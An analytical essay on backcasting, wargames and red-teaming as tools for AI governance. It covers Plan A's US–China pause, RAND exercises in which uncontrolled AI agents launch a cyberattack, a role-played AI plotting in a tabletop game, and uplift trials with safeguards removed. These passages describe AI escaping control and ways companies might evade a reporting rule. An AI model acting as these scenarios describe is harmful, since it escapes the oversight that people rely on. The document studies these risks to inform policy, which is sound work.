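John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, proposed the method under this name in 1982, building on work by the American energy analyst Amory Lovins. Energy forecasters at the time mostly extended past growth in demand. A government that builds enough power stations to meet such a forecast has good reason to encourage people to use the electricity, so the forecast can help make itself come true. Robinson wanted analysts to ask instead which energy system a country wanted and whether it could get there.

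In *Futures under Glass* (1990) he divided the work into six steps:

1. Decide what the study is for, what it covers and how far ahead it looks.
2. Set the goals and their limits, with targets where possible. An example would be using 40 percent less energy in 25 years without new nuclear plants.
3. Describe the present system.
4. List what the analysts will take as given, such as population growth.
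5. Describe the end state and some points along the way, and revise them until they fit together.
6. Work out the social, economic and environmental effects and compare them with the goals. If they clash, go back and change something.

Planners then compare the present system with the end state to identify which policies the country would need and what stands in their way. Simple arithmetic can rule out some plans. To use 40 percent less energy after 25 years, the country must cut its use by about 2 percent a year. If it starts ten years late, it must cut by about 3.3 percent a year to meet the same deadline. Planners can calculate the effect of a delay this way, but not whether voters would accept the policy.

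Unlike a forecast, a backcast can describe a future that nobody expects. Writers of ordinary scenario sets try to cover several futures without preferring one, but backcasters have to choose a goal. In *Future Subjunctive* (2003), Robinson argued for letting the participants work out that goal during the exercise instead of fixing it beforehand. That suits AI, where people agree on very little about the future they want.

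### The RAND workshop

RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to current decisions, tried backcasting on AI in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for starting at the end. Possible futures multiply quickly as people look further ahead, and a fixed ending limits how many they have to consider. People also tend to stay anchored in the present, and starting at the end anchors them in that future instead.

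The organisers supplied two good futures set in 2045. In "Rising Choir", robots do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, billions of people vote through an open-source AI tool, and the world economy is 20 times larger. In "The Singularis", people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony and work ten hours a week. Each group took one future and imagined that it had written a best-selling book explaining how the world got there, including what people had done between 2025 and 2030 and which surprises had helped or got in the way. A journalist then interviewed the groups about their books.

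Both groups spent much of the morning disputing the futures. The Rising Choir group doubted the economic growth, with good reason, since a twentyfold increase in 20 years requires growth of about 16 percent a year. The Singularis group did find a path, in which patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI enhancements as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the enhancements would gradually go beyond treating disease.

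Over lunch the organisers presented historical cases on machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that followed new technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. In the broader afternoon discussions, participants wanted regulators with more technical expertise and more flexible rules, new approaches to monopoly, and cooperation among many countries instead of between pairs. Some thought AI services might end up regulated like water or electricity. These ideas are reasonable, but a backcast should also give dates and identify who would act first, and the proceedings do neither.

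Lempert and colleagues would improve the workshop by letting participants write their own futures, supporting the futures with more detail and data, and inviting a wider range of people, since most of the 12 already had some connection to RAND or the institute. They did not formally evaluate whether the history had helped. The discussion changed after lunch, but by then the groups had also had a morning's practice and had already raised their objections. To test the effect of the history, the organisers suggest running several workshops and giving the historical cases to only some of them. They also had no comparison for backcasting itself, so nobody knows whether an ordinary discussion among the same 12 people would have produced the same list.

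The AI group had not agreed on what a good future with AI would look like, and spent the morning arguing about it. An earlier RAND exercise on ending road deaths in the United States, by contrast, had gathered people who already wanted that outcome.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled *Plan A*, goes into far more detail. Its writers, several of whom also worked on *AI 2027*, want humanity to avoid catastrophe and flourish, and they would delay superintelligence until 2040 to achieve this. They don't expect governments to adopt the policies they recommend, but they try to predict what would follow if governments did.

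The writers tell the story forwards, but as in a backcast, the goal dictates what the American government does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote part of the text, the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats where cheating pays. The main steps are these:

- In 2029, the US and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect.
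- In the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise together. They have to publish their research.
- In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Governments use huge numbers of these systems to work on making AI safe, and share out the new wealth through a citizens' dividend.
- Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems have the right goals, they give AI the final say over such things as nuclear launches. Superintelligence follows.

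The writers also considered how long the pause could last. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. China or the US could use the untraced 1.5 percent of chips for a secret project, though they think it would need more than ten years to become decisive. Training also needs less computing power over time, until a dangerous system could fit on hardware that nobody can monitor. These limits, which work like the constraints in Robinson's second step, are why the plan aims for a pause of roughly a decade instead of a century.

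Kokotajlo thinks the plan is unlikely to happen. According to the published summary of an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he puts the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happens.

### Scenario scrutiny

The writers tested their proposal with scenario scrutiny, the story-writing test that had already shown them how much verification technology was missing. AI Futures lists other problems the test can expose. A call for "democratic" development of AI may turn out to be empty when someone has to describe what it would involve. Retraining schemes may have helped after earlier waves of automation, but a writer who imagines AI doing all office work has to say which jobs people would retrain for. Anyone who wants to beat China to AGI has to say what the US would do with its lead in the year before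 China caught up.

A policy can pass this test and still be bad. AI Futures compares the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but not treat as enough reason to hire the builder. For a small measure, the group suggests imagining a future in which it makes a difference, then asking how contrived the events leading there had to be.

### When the starting point moves

In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Four months after publication, Lifland and colleagues expected automated AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A plan that begins with a treaty in 2029 could therefore begin too late.

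Moving the deal earlier disrupts some steps more than others. According to Astral Codex Ten, the verification technology would take one to two years to get ready. For a deal at the start of 2029, engineers could begin in 2027. For a deal by the end of 2027, they would have had to begin between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, so by December 2026 only the one-year estimate still fits. The politics is harder to speed up. In the story, the 2028 presidential election is largely about AI and the winner acts the next year, but nobody can move the election to an earlier date.

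Other dates in the story hardly matter. AI development resumes in January 2030, but Larsen (2026) explains in *Plan A*, a post on open problems, that governments could extend the pause if they were not yet confident in their protections against theft of the models. They only need to be able to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. A step that waits for a condition is more likely to remain usable when forecasts change than one tied to a calendar date.

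The order of the steps can change too. By late July, Kokotajlo thought the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues this would also slow China, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Larsen lists this version among the alternatives someone should write out in full.

The forecast could also be wrong in the other direction. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that the plan does not describe what to do if self-improvement stalls. The criticism is fair because a government that had spent years relocating chips and restricting research would then need to know which measures to drop.

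### Objections and replies

The loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so nobody should accept sacrifices to slow it down. Mowshowitz, who collected the responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagrees about the timing but accepts that anyone who believes this should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He suggests that the two sides agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could agree because they expect the triggers never to be met. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would keep the agreement, since they have already ignored several supposed warning signs. Unemployment would also be a late trigger. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, so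 research could be mostly automated while unemployment still looked normal.

Critics also find the politics unbelievable. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the story depends on American leaders accepting the group's view of AI by 2028, and that it leaves out a government takeover of the companies. Others think China would never sign a deal that kept it behind. Mowshowitz replies that crises make impossible policies possible, as the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020 did. That is true, but a crisis could just as easily lead to a takeover, which weakens his argument as a defence of this particular deal.

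The writer and investor Ramez Naam calls the controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism, though he accepts that the group intends the opposite. But the plan spreads AI across many companies and countries, and Mowshowitz argues that democracies already impose heavier restrictions for worse reasons. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, worries that if the deal fails after years of building data centres, companies could race with far more computing power than before. The group proposes making new data centres easy to destroy, so that if the deal collapsed, everyone would be roughly back where they started. Larsen also suggests a version that limits the chips themselves.

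The most useful criticism came from a commenter who applied the group's own test to the AI Futures Project's plan by writing a short story about an American regulator with 200 staff. In the story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method, and academics suspect that the method has made its model smarter. The regulator is busy with complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish, and by the time it raises the matter, other companies have copied the method. When a worrying safety result appears, the president has other priorities. The commenter concluded that governments should dismantle the chip supply chain instead, because factories are easier to control than ideas. One of the plan's writers replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would then give its owner a larger advantage.

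Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, rejects a grand plan and prefers to muddle through. Mowshowitz thinks muddling through is a very bad strategy, but critics from complexity theory recommend something close to it. The record of earlier backcasts is therefore relevant to this disagreement.

### What happened to the Dutch backcasts

In the 1990s, Dutch planners used backcasting to look for sustainable technologies several decades ahead. In *The Impact and Spin-off of Participatory Backcasting* (2011), Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt followed up three Dutch exercises five to ten years after they ended. The exercises covered protein foods that could replace meat, the use of the same rural land for several purposes, and how households shop, cook and eat.

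The first two exercises led to further research and to projects involving companies and public bodies, but the household exercise led to very little. Even the successful ones produced activity only in niches, small protected settings that might later grow, and did not transform Dutch food or farming. Quist and colleagues concluded that follow-up can be substantial but is not automatic. It depended partly on people who kept promoting the vision and on institutions that backed them.

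Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. But the study suggests that backcasting is better at bringing together people who will work on a problem than at producing a route they then follow. Even this effect took years, and there may be only months for the reporting rule.

### Can anyone follow the path forwards?

Working backwards from a goal is good at finding what the goal requires. For example, two countries that distrust each other will need some way to verify a treaty, however events unfold. Working backwards is much worse at showing that a list of steps is enough, because each step changes what other people do next. If a government begins inspecting data centres, companies may move their research abroad, and then the next step in the plan no longer makes sense.

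Even the necessary steps depend on what the planners thought of. Kokotajlo's team initially put the deal with China first, but later decided that domestic regulation could come before it. So I trust the first steps of a backcast much more than the later ones, and would redo the exercise whenever the evidence changes.

Early steps deserve more trust if they appear in backcasts from different endings. In the RAND workshop, the Singularis group and later the full meeting worried about the government's lack of AI expertise. Kokotajlo also wants more expertise in government, though he starts from a very different story. The agreement might partly reflect shared opinions in Washington, but building expertise is cheap compared with relocating the world's chips.

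Krier's approach has trouble with steps that must be prepared in advance. Officials who muddle through can adjust a rule as they learn, but they cannot hire experienced inspectors or invent a measuring device at short notice.

### Working back from a reporting rule that works

Suppose officials want arrangements in place by the end of 2027 so that when AI begins to do most of the research at a leading company, someone in government hears within days, can check the report, and has the power to respond. The table works backwards from that date. The 180 days come from the House bill, and the other two durations are guesses.

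| What has to exist | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| A decision on which companies and models the law covers | 180 days after the law passes | Law passed by 4 July 2027 |
| A definition of "most of the research" that two companies have tried out | 4 months, finished before the law passes | Early March 2027 |
| Inspectors who can read research logs and keep secrets | 9 months | End of March 2027 |

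The House bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce it and get it through both chambers in about six months. If AI takes over most research by the middle of 2027 instead, the law would have to pass around New Year, and officials should have started on the other two rows in September 2026. But officials can hire inspectors and test a definition before the law passes, and neither would be wasted if progress stalled.

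The response needs preparation too. Kokotajlo supports, among other measures, limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on research, for example to 20 percent, with the rest going to customers. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, halving the computing power would make it about 1.7 times slower, so six months of progress would take about ten months. Inspectors can also count machines more easily than they can measure how much of the thinking AI did, although they would still have to find out what the machines were doing.

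Scenario scrutiny then reveals a gap. With rivals so close behind, a company would know before it filed a report that it could lose its place by slowing down alone. The rule would help only if the government had the power to slow all the leading companies together, including the one that reported. The House bill restricts how governments may use a report and doesn't grant that power.

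## Wargames and tabletop exercises with human players

Before a company files a report that could slow it down, its managers will want to know what rivals are filing and what the government will do with the reports. Planners who write a backcast have to guess how the companies and the government will act, since they write every part themselves. A wargame assigns those parts to different people, who each have to decide without knowing what the others will do.

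### The parts of a game

One example is Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build powerful AI. A typical session lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Usually four teams take part, some playing governments such as China and the United States and others companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

The organisers of a wargame write the starting situation and give each team goals, resources and sometimes facts that the other teams lack. The teams then make their moves, openly or in secret, in rounds that stand for days, months or years. An umpire, or game master, decides what the moves achieve. If one team tries to steal another's AI model, the umpire may roll dice, consult a table or simply rule that the theft worked. The next round starts from the result. In the debrief afterwards, the players explain what they did and why, and often learn only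 then what the others had been hiding.

In many tabletop exercises, no one plays the rivals. The players talk through a crisis as one team, and the organisers have already decided what happens next.

### Does playing the parts help people predict?

In a study published in 2002, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts, including a nurses' dispute and a protest by artists who had occupied a museum. He disguised the cases and asked game theorists, and other people using only their own judgement, which of a few possible decisions the parties would reach. A third group acted out each conflict in the roles of the parties, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

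| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Random guessing would have been right a little over a quarter of the time. In a 2005 follow-up with eight conflicts, role-play was right 62 percent of the time, while the game theorists did little better than chance.

Green and J. Scott Armstrong later tested a simpler version, asking people to imagine themselves as each party and think through what it would do, without acting anything out. Novices got 33 percent right and experts 31 percent, against 28 percent for chance, while groups that acted out the roles got 60 percent. The gain therefore seems to come from people having to respond to others who want something different. An official who only imagines how an AI company would react to a reporting rule is using the method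 that did little better than chance in this experiment.

These results may not fully apply to AI. The disputes had a few parties and a clear question to settle, and most of the evidence comes from two researchers who promoted the method. An AI game also involves several decisions, each depending on the last. If players got each one right 64 percent of the time, they would get all four of four decisions right only 17 percent of the time.

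### Where the designer's assumptions return

Players bring surprises, but the designer has already decided who gets a seat, how the umpire will rule and how fast AI improves.

The AI is the hardest role to fill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played it in a game run by the AI Futures Project. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he recalls that each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI he played became steadily more capable. He points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. But someone asked to play a powerful AI may also plot more than a real system would. One player may also be too few, because a company could run a million copies of its AI under different instructions, and the copies need not share one plan.

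Umpires have to make rulings quickly, and when they have only minutes to judge an inventive strategy, it tends to succeed if it sounds believable to them. The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, had about 40 players in roles that included venture capitalists and the Chinese government, and a game master resolved their deals over three rounds. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* calls the idea extremely interesting but the game too lightweight.

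The best-known case of umpires overruling a player is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then launched a simulated surprise missile attack that sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the ships and restarted the exercise. They also told Van Riper's side to turn on its radars so that the Americans could find and destroy them. Van Riper gave up his command and complained that the organisers had scripted the outcome.

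The organisers restarted the game because thousands of real troops had assembled for a few weeks to practise and would have gained little from a game that ended in early defeat. But the game was also supposed to test new ways of fighting, and after the restart nobody could learn much about those. Anyone who runs a game to test a policy should decide beforehand what to do if the policy fails on the first day.

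The pace of AI progress is harder for players to challenge, because it looks like part of the game's background. According to the AI 2027 website, the AI Futures Project has run its game more than 30 times. Players have included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The 2026 Montreal session announced in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* opens in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee, and progress accelerates from there.

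In terms of the growth model used earlier, the designers fix *k* below 1 before play begins, so players can learn how people might behave during a takeoff but not whether one is coming. The theft is also part of the opening, so its appearance in every game is no evidence of how likely it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on their exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, and the game then took its starting point from the story. If both end in the same kind of race, the two results count as one piece of evidence.

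### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising produced

The idea for Intelligence Rising came from *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey that compares novels, expert books, polls and workshops as ways to think about AI. Avin finds that single experts predict badly, partly because their view is limited and they miss hidden feedback. He thinks participatory methods such as role-play may be the most promising, as long as they are realistic and use data.

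Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, about 200 hours in all. They drew their lessons from the experience of three facilitators. Four patterns kept coming back:

- Companies and governments raced each other, and the race made the world less stable.
- Teams stole from each other, so cybersecurity mattered a great deal.
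- Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events.
- Teams reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile.

Axios also reports that teams that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers said this concern had grown over time.

The games ended in mid-2024, so their results can be roughly checked against later events. The companies are clearly racing, but anyone following AI in 2024 could have predicted that, and a game that starts with players as rival companies and governments was likely to produce a race.

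Espionage is a stronger candidate for a useful warning from the games. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. Ding had copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres while planning a business in China, though he did so in 2022 and 2023, when the games were already under way. Rivals have also found a method that doesn't require a spy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude and train their own models on the answers. A game in which theft only means stealing a file of weights would leave out this method.

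Policy has been slow, but not always reactive. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a disaster, and duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems. The United States comes closer to a pattern of slow, reactive policy. The House reporting bill has not become law, and company executives expect politicians to act only after a catastrophe.

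The warning about fragile agreements is largely untested. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a non-binding declaration that about 60 countries accepted. The United States and China have no binding agreement to limit AI development, and no one has built AI powerful enough to tempt a rival into a military strike.

The patterns have held up reasonably well where events have tested them, but they are so broad that it is hard to see what would have contradicted them. They also rest on facilitators' memories, and people who have run a game for four years will remember the sessions that fitted their ideas. The facilitators could fix both problems in future games by recording whether a treaty was signed, in which round, and who broke it.

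### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND uses a shorter game that it can repeat more often. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" exercises, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. In the reported runs, the players act as members of the US National Security Council and have to recommend a course of action to the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds over two turns. Notetakers record what the players wanted to know, which tools they wished they had and which plans they thought should already exist.

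In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the first turn, all four groups struggled to respond because the response they wanted depended on who was responsible. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if it was China, build a coalition that included China if it was terrorists, and work with China at once to lock down networks if an AI was acting alone. They could not do all of these, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A week after the attack in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched it and are spreading worldwide.

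This finding is useful for anyone deciding how valuable an attribution team would be. But the script withheld the attacker's identity, which made attribution the obvious thing to discuss. The second turn also happens regardless of what the players recommend in the first, and nobody plays China or the AI. The exercise therefore shows what American officials and analysts would want in a crisis, but little about how an opponent would respond.

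The choice of players matters too. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts from RAND and similar organisations, nine of them junior. The researchers wanted a mix of backgrounds, but a junior analyst playing the Secretary of Defense has no experience of defending decisions before Congress.

The short format has let RAND run many games. Girven, one of the researchers who run them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by autumn 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten games with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, reports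 that players in nearly all of 26 games about economic disruption warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets.

The players were nearly unanimous, but they had come to an exercise about economic disruption caused by AGI, so they had little chance to discover that AGI might disrupt the economy less than they feared. Their warning is good evidence that people from government, business and civil society have no plan they trust, but much weaker evidence about how many jobs will be lost.

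Two of these exercises deal with something close to the reporting question. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for support. The players had to judge whether the claim was true before they could decide anything else. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures.

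Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran the same kind of exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed. The officials had no independent way to test the model, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also spent time arguing about whether the situation counted as a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

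A government that receives a report on automated research would face both problems. It would need people who could check the figure and an agreed threshold at which ministers have to meet. Agreeing on when to meet is easier than agreeing on what to do, and it fits Sarma and colleagues' advice against automatic responses. Nobody in these exercises played a company deciding what to disclose, so they cover only what happens once a government has a report.

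### Games inside the AI companies

In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately gaming out the public and political backlash after a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

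OpenAI's account is milder. A spokesperson said that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi names no executives and describes no rules, teams or results, so it is unclear how much of this was strictly wargaming and how much was ordinary crisis planning.

According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives believe that regulation cannot pass now and want to shape the laws politicians will pass after a disaster. The companies' planners also expect Democrats to move quickly against AI and then find that the economy depends on building it.

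If that is right, lawmakers who write a reporting rule in the week after a disaster will face people who have already practised negotiating it. Officials who had played through such a week in an exercise would at least know which requests to expect.

### Games that came true

Some games have matched later events without changing what governments did. In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games, Sigma I and Sigma II, on the war in Vietnam. Senior officials took part in the second, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In the games, bombing failed to stop North Vietnam, which stepped up its effort in the South. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and by 1968 it had more than half a million troops in Vietnam. LeMay believed that heavier bombing would work, so he could attribute the games' result to too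 little bombing.

Crimson Contagion, run by the US health department from January to August 2019, simulated a new influenza strain that travellers brought back from China and that infected 110 million Americans, killing 586,000. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of money and equipment. Covid-19 reached the United States within about three months, and all of these problems appeared again. Three months was too short to fix them, so their recurrence is stronger evidence that preparation started late than that officials ignored advice.

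People also remember these games because their predictions came true. Nobody has compiled a comparable list of games whose predicted wars and epidemics never happened, so nobody can say how often games' predictions are correct.

Wargaming was more successful at the US Naval War College. Between the world wars, officers there played out a war with Japan more than a hundred times. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later wrote that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. The officers had years to absorb the lessons, and they were learning to fight a war that somebody else would decide on. To act on the lessons of the Sigma games, officials would have had to give up a policy that many of them already favoured, which is much harder to achieve in a week.

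A reporting rule needs both kinds of learning. In a game, an official can practise reading a report and calling the right people. Persuading a government to take on new powers over the companies is closer to the Sigma case, and a game alone will probably not do it.

### One game is one draw

A single game follows one of many possible paths. If one player changes, or the same players return the next day, the team playing China may sign a treaty it refused before. Organisers therefore repeat their games, and the table shows how much this helps. For an event that happens in every game played, it gives the lowest underlying frequency that would still produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time.

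| Games played | It happens every time, so it would happen in at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of games |
| 4 | 47% of games |
| 10 | 74% of games |
| 43 | 93% of games |

A single game rules out almost nothing. Even when four games end the same way, as in Robot Insurgency, that result might occur only about half the time if the game were played many more times. An event that never happens in 43 games could still happen in up to 7 percent of future games, which is far too often to ignore if the event is a nuclear exchange.

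These figures assume that the games are independent and identical, but real ones rarely are. They share facilitators and draw players from the same circles, and the RAND team adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. More importantly, the percentages describe outcomes in the game, which may differ from those in the world. If the umpire's table makes theft too easy, running a thousand games will only make the inflated theft rate look more certain.

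Organisers can measure the effect of an assumption by changing it. For example, they could make theft easy in half the games and hard in the other half, then compare how often the teams sign a treaty. If the true signing rates were 60 and 30 percent, they would need about 42 games of each version for a good chance of detecting the difference. Those 84 games would take more than seven years at the pace of Intelligence Rising, but less than two at RAND's first-year pace. RAND's shorter game makes such comparisons more practical, though the longer Intelligence Rising gives players time to betray each other.

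A single game can be enough to discover a way around a rule, or a question that a participating official cannot answer. If one player finds a way around a rule, it exists even if 20 other groups miss it. A single game is a poor basis for estimating how often such things would occur.

### The reporting question as a short game

A game on the reporting rule needs only four players and an afternoon. Two play leading American companies, one plays a foreign company that the law does not cover, and one plays the Department of Commerce official who receives the reports. The umpire gives each company a private card with the share of its AI research that AI does and the speed of its progress. The leader's share is 60 percent and the follower's is 52 percent, both above the 50 percent at which a report is due.

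Each of three rounds stands for three months. The companies decide what to report and how much computing power to use for research. The official sees only the reports and can inspect one company per round.

We can guess some of the result from incentives alone. Suppose the government can slow only a company that reports. The leader then has a strong incentive to hide, and the fines in the House bill would hardly deter it. At $2 million a day, the fine for hiding for 90 days would be $180 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, the expected fine is $45 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every eight hours. The follower would hide too, and both would race.

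If the government can instead slow all the American companies at once, the follower might report early, because a general slowdown would stop the leader from pulling further away. It might even exaggerate its figure to cause one. The leader would still prefer to keep quiet, so the official would hear first from the company that matters less. The foreign company would keep racing in both versions, and its progress would give the American companies their best argument against any slowdown.

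However, Green's game theorists worked out moves from incentives in roughly this way, and they were right 37 percent of the time. Human players may behave differently. The leading company's chief executive might report the figure for fear that an employee will leak it, or the two companies might quietly agree on a way of counting that keeps both below 50 percent.

Former employees should play the companies, since current staff are unlikely to show a regulator how they would evade a rule. A civil servant who would do the job in reality should play the official. Before play begins, the organisers should set the chance that an inspection uncovers a false report. They should run the game with both a low and a high value, because nobody knows the true one, and with both versions of the government's powers.

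In the debrief, the companies turn over their cards and explain how they reached their figures. If the leading company stayed under the threshold by recording automated experiments as product testing, the people drafting the rule have a loophole to close, regardless of how many companies would try it.

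## Red-team simulations and games played by language models

In a wargame, each side pursues its own goals. A former employee playing an AI company might come across a loophole in the reporting rule while trying to beat a rival, but a plan may also go unchallenged because nobody had a reason to attack it. A red team looks only for loopholes, because the organisers have told it to make the rule fail. The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which the red side represented the Soviet Union.

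### The steps of a red-team exercise

In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested how regulators license companies to buy radioactive material for industrial equipment. Their exercise had all the usual steps:

1. The organisers choose a target, in this case the licensing process.
2. They decide what the attackers may use. The investigators could invent companies and had a telephone, a fax machine and a computer, but no inside help.
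3. They say in advance what counts as success, which here meant a genuine licence.
4. They choose a comparison group. One application went to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission and another to Maryland, which runs its own licensing.
5. They report what worked to somebody who can fix it. GAO told a Senate subcommittee.

The federal commission issued a licence to one invented company within 28 days without meeting anyone. Maryland told the other that it would inspect the premises, and the investigators withdrew the application. Two applications are too few to rank the regulators, but the comparison showed that the planned inspection had stopped the attack.

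A red team needs a comparison group to support a causal claim, such as that a site visit stops fraud or that AI makes an attack easier. It doesn't need one to show that a weakness exists, since obtaining a genuine licence for one invented company is enough to prove that.

### Attacks on a draft law

In December 2017, Congress was about to pass the biggest rewrite of the American tax code in 30 years. *The Games They Will Play*, by thirteen tax specialists, most of them law professors, listed many ways around the draft. The bill capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. The specialists pointed out that a state could cut residents' state tax bills in return for gifts to a state fund, because gifts to charity would stay deductible.

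Congress passed the bill about two weeks later with this gap still in it. New York, New Jersey and Connecticut passed laws in 2018 to exploit it, and the Treasury did not close it until June 2019. States also found that they could tax certain businesses instead of their owners, since the cap did not apply to businesses. The tax authorities accepted that method in 2020, and most states with an income tax now offer it.

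The specialists correctly predicted how people would behave, which many scenarios fail to do. But they had an easier job than scenario writers, because they could read the exact words that taxpayers would later read and they knew what taxpayers wanted. The case gives no success rate, since calculating one would also require counting the listed games that nobody went on to play. It does show that an accurate red team is of little use to lawmakers who will vote in two weeks whatever it finds. In 2022 Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed using AI to search new tax laws for such games before the laws take effect, which would at least save time.

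### Trials with and without AI help

AI companies and governments also want to know whether a model would help someone who intends serious harm. Researchers give the same task to people with and without AI and compare the results, because the model's answers alone don't show whether a search engine would have helped as much.

In January 2024, RAND published an early trial of this kind, which tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. In its main comparison, about a dozen teams of three worked for up to seven weeks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably raise the risk.

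The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. With about four teams in each group, AI would have had to raise scores by roughly 2.4 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An increase that large would put the typical AI-assisted team ahead of 99 percent of the teams without AI.

Anthropic reported a different result in May 2025. It gave small groups of eight to ten people up to two days for a written planning task. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help.

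Two trials published in February 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI helps novices with biology. Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to eight weeks of practical laboratory work with or without AI. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, against 6.6 percent of the others, or about nine people in total. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its performance at 1.4 times the other group's, but the uncertainty ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might even have been a hindrance. Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat specialists on three of the four tests that had specialist scores.

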